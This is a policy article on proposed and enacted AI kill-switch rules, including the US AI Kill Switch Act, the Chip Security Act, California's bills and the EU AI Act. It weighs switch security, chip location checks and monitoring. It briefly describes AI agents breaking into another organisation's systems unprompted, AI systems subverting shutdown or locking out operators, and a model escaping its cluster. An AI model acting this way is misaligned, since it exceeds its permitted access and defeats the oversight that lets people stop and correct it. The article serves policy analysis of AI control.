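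## Should governments require kill switches in AI models and chips?

Operators can adopt most of the protections described so far without a law. A law would matter for companies that choose not to adopt them, and for emergencies in which a company and a government disagree about stopping a system. The US Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists a kill switch among the ideas before lawmakers but found no consensus on which of them could become law.

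Lawmakers use "kill switch" for two different requirements. One would require developers to be able to shut down the models they run, and would leave the switch under their control. The other would require chips to have a feature that lets someone other than the owner disable them after sale. A lawmaker can support the first without supporting the second. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the main bill on developers, also cosponsors a chip bill that disclaims any requirement for a kill switch, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

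### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expects few companies to reach that revenue threshold.

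These tests leave two gaps. The bill does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model in an internal test. A newly launched model also has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill might not cover it until the following January or later, unless officials treat a family of models as one technology. The Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year and could close both gaps.

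Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop a model producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, including throttling a system, disabling one capability, and moving a dependent service to a backup or an earlier version of the model. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, lists throttling with the required abilities, but the bill lets the department consider it without having to require it. Officials would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

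The department could also issue emergency orders. The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of control. The company, not the government, would carry out the order. It would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

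Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not afford to defy an order for long. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year earns about $55 million a day and could pay the fine out of that revenue.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January 2027. If it does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. Its chances may then improve, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

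### Would the switch have to be secure?

The bill would require a company to have a shutdown capability, but not to test it or secure it against attack. Officials would conduct the bill's only audit after an emergency order, to check whether the company had obeyed. A company could therefore be unaware that its switch did not work until the government ordered it to use it.

Officials might fill part of this gap. The word "maintain" arguably implies that the capability must work, and the department could require tests in its rules. CISA would also have to publish standards for shutting down a system, but these would be voluntary and due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rules.

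Another clause weakens the incentive to test. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill. But the clause makes no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose switch failed during a real emergency could apparently avoid a penalty by repairing it within 30 days.

The reporting duty has a similar gap. A company would have 15 days to report interference with a shutdown instruction, or an AI system that subverted its own shutdown mechanism. But if a human intruder disabled the switch and nobody had yet tried to use it, the company would apparently have nothing to report, because the intruder would not have interfered with an instruction and no AI system would have caused the fault. Officials most need to hear about this kind of attack, which resembles the Triton malware attack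 at the Saudi refinery.

The bill also does not specify how a company should check that an emergency order is genuine. An attacker who convincingly impersonated the department might get a company to shut down its own service. Staff could phone a known official before acting, which takes minutes, but the company and the department would have to agree on that procedure in advance. A signed order would be quicker to check but would bring back the problem of protecting the signing key.

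The bill would exempt non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so an attacker could not use those laws to get a description of a company's kill switch. The exemption would also keep that description from independent researchers who might find flaws in the switch.

### Other duties on developers

On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a quicker route that a single objection can block. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further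 delay.

Paul's objection is much weaker against H.R. 9917, whose thresholds exclude almost everyone. Kennedy's bill would let the company decide whether to use the switch, while Lieu's would let the government order its use. Kennedy summed up his requirement by saying that an advanced model sold in the United States "has got to have a kill switch". That summary doesn't specify how well the switch must work or who must protect it.

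California came close to adopting a stronger rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including of training, for every copy they controlled. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with the bill's safety duties, including the shutdown capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety practices, including how they protect unreleased model weights, and to report serious incidents, but as enacted it does not require a kill switch.

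The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, though its duties for "high-risk" systems had not begun to apply by late 2026. Article 14 requires that people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires the same systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, and providers must assess whether a system conforms before they sell it. Read together, these requirements would make a provider responsible for the security of the stop button too. But the high-risk category depends on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, so it may not include a general-purpose agent.

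Separate EU rules already require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the rules do not specify a mechanism for carrying out that order.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Shutdown duty | Security or testing of the mechanism |
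|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Developer must be able to stop and shut down its system | None required; voluntary standards; audit after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate | Developer must have a kill switch | Not part of Kennedy's summary |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Full shutdown of copies the developer controls | Yearly outside audit of compliance |
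| California SB 53 | In force | None | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not yet applicable | Stop button or similar procedure | General cybersecurity duty and conformity assessment |

Other bills in Congress contain provisions that a stronger American rule could use. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. The FRONTIER Act deals with third-party audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new duties in those areas, which might have prevented a state from requiring outside audits of a shutdown mechanism. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its Democratic sponsor was reworking it to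 override only weaker state laws.

### The Chip Security Act

No American bill close to passage would put a kill switch in chips. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, is meant to locate chips. As introduced in May 2025, it would have had the commerce secretary require a location-checking mechanism in advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. Two months later, a proposed replacement text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let exporters rely instead on periodic inspections at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that controlled the chips, or "ping-based" checks.

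In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds, which includes travel in both directions, means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check is too coarse to identify a building, but it can distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Beijing. It fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and uses it to answer from a computer near the server.

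A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. According to a summary written before the vote by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, chips would need a means of location verification before export, companies would have to report credible signs of diversion, and the government would study what further security mechanisms to add, if any. An earlier version would also have required companies to report signs that somebody had tampered with the mechanism, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. H.R. 9917 has no such duty for shutdown switches, though a duty to report tampering does not set a standard for how much tampering the mechanism must withstand.

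Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill leads towards a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" one. But the clause it quotes only prevents the law from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) A chip maker could still add an off-switch by choice, and another law could require one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also notes that the study of further mechanisms would include ones that degrade a chip's performance or shut it off. The critics are therefore right that the bill leaves the possibility open, but Congress would have to decide separately to require a switch.

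The bill's chances improved sharply in the first days of December 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. Lawmakers wanted to attach it to the yearly defence bill, which President Trump would find hard to veto. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%. Unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it later that day, and that the chip bills had changed little in the negotiations. By 4 December the final defence bill had not appeared, and neither chamber had voted on it.

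### What Nvidia and China object to

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export limits. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one. In August, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the chip. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its stated worry may not have been the only reason.

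A few days after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's case under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a hard-wired control would be a flaw that the owner could not remove and that hackers would look for, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He compared buying such a chip to buying a car from a dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some people had pointed to phones that owners can wipe remotely after a theft. Reber answered that such features are optional and that the owner controls them.

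Nvidia has since partly shifted its position on chip tracking. Eastland reports that an industry group Nvidia belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report processors' locations for US government audits. The requirement is consistent with Reber's argument in that the software locates chips without disabling them. It is harder to reconcile with his defence of remote features as the owner's choice, because these customers can no longer refuse.

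### Would a required switch be a single point of failure?

Reber's objection is strong against a simple design in which one irreplaceable key could disable every AI chip of a certain model.

Engineers can partly address this problem with independent security blocks, quorum signatures, separate keys for each batch and stop-only channels. Together these limit the damage from a single theft or mistake, though none of them removes the danger of a wrongful stop.

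Defenders of off-switches can also point out that chip makers already hold a key that could be used to disable their chips, since whoever can sign a chip's firmware can write a version that stops the chip from working. An attacker with that key would still have to install the firmware on each machine. An operating licence adds another risk, because an attacker could stop the chips by disabling the authoriser, without installing anything on them.

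Timing favours Nvidia's side for now, because the designs that best answer Reber's objections are years away. A government that required a switch in 2027 would probably end up with the firmware licence, which in its simplest form relies on one signing key.

Requiring developers to build kill switches raises the problem in a milder form, because each company would build its own switch and an attacker who captured one would not gain control of the others. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that even this would be disastrous. It opens with a rogue AI that has attacked air traffic control and locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless, but having no switch would leave the operators no better off. The example therefore supports putting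 the switch where the AI system cannot reach it.

### Would foreign buyers accept the chips?

China's questions about the H20 show that suspicion of a kill switch can cause trouble for a seller even if no switch exists. An American law requiring one would give foreign buyers a stronger reason to worry, and some would turn to other suppliers, so the switch would cover a shrinking share of the world's AI chips. The committee version of the Chip Security Act reflects a related concern, since it would require a yearly comparison of foreign advanced chips with American ones.

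One good answer to fears of a hidden backdoor is to publish the design of the security circuits and let buyers check sample chips against it. Nvidia could have supported its denial with evidence if it had let Chinese engineers examine the H20 in this way.

Inspecting a chip does little to reassure a buyer who fears a publicly known off-switch, because the inspection would only confirm that a foreign government could turn the chip off. The buyer would want a share of the control, or a guarantee that certain work could always continue, and either would weaken the switch. Location checks are easier to accept because a chip that reports its position keeps working, but they still reveal to another country how many chips a buyer has and roughly where they are.

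### Who decides, and what goes off?

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who activates a kill switch, what it shuts off, and when its use is justified.

Under H.R. 9917, the homeland security secretary may order a shutdown, and the company carries it out. The company may also stop its own system at any time. The bill is less clear about what a shutdown covers. It does not define "shut down" or mention a model's training or copies that a customer runs on its own machines. The company must preserve the weights, so the model can run again later, but the bill does not set an expiry date for an order or specify who may lift it.

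The bill lets the secretary order a shutdown only after an incident has occurred, even if there is strong evidence that one is coming. But the bill defines incidents broadly, and they need not have harmed anyone. A system need only have pursued a goal its developer did not intend, for instance by disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define. An official who wanted a pretext for a shutdown could probably find one, although any order would have to be proportionate and the secretary would have to report on it to Congress.

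The US government has already used export controls to shut down AI models in effect, so the fear that a government might misuse a kill switch is not hypothetical. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. The department needed no special mechanism in the models to do this. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may take such action.

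The episode weakens the argument that rejecting a kill-switch law prevents the government from having that power. H.R. 9917 would at least require a finding, proportionate measures, a report to Congress and a route to court. But it would not repeal the export powers, so an official could choose whichever law had fewer conditions.

Some campaigners want governments to hold the switch themselves. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, imagines a regulator that receives evidence of an imminent emergency and needs to stop several companies' systems at once. Telephoning each company could take too long. A direct government channel would be faster, but an intruder who captured it could also stop all those systems at once, and the wiretap systems that American law requires are a discouraging precedent for the security of such channels. If each company keeps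 its own switch, someone there can notice a forged order before carrying it out. Anadolu confirms that H.R. 9917 would not give officials direct access to developers' servers.

Companies that control their own kill switches may wait too long to use them, because stopping a product loses money. Customers provide a partial check. According to TechTarget, some companies already write provisions resembling kill switches into their contracts with AI suppliers. Software firms also sell switches to businesses that deploy agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Customers have little way to verify this without an independent test,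 which no American bill yet requires. These switches also protect only the customers who use them, and cannot stop a model that escapes from its developer's own cluster.

### Monitoring or a last resort?

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate focuses on the wrong problem and that policymakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. He told NBC News that AI systems are not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", as Giella reports.

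The events of July 2026 support only half of that. OpenAI's agents got into another organisation's computers without anyone telling them to, but OpenAI shut them down. This took days, mostly because staff had to recognise the danger and find everything they needed to stop. That delay is a reason to take Gates's emphasis on monitoring seriously.

A hypothetical example shows how far his argument goes. A stop succeeds only if somebody notices the problem, decides to act and has a switch that works. Suppose monitoring catches 50% of dangerous incidents in time, staff then make the right decision 90% of the time, and the switch works 90% of the time. The chance of stopping an incident is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%. Making the switch 99% reliable raises this only to about 45%, while improving monitoring to catch 80% of incidents raises it to about 65%. With these numbers, the next dollar should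 go to monitoring. But without a working switch, the chance is zero however good the monitoring is.

The calculation also treats the switch's reliability as fixed, but an attacker or a hostile AI system would try to lower it. If tampering reduced reliability from 90% to 10%, even the improved monitoring would lead to a successful stop only about 7% of the time. A monitoring rule like the one Gates prefers could help if it also covered the shutdown mechanism, so that a disabled switch raised an alarm before anyone needed it.
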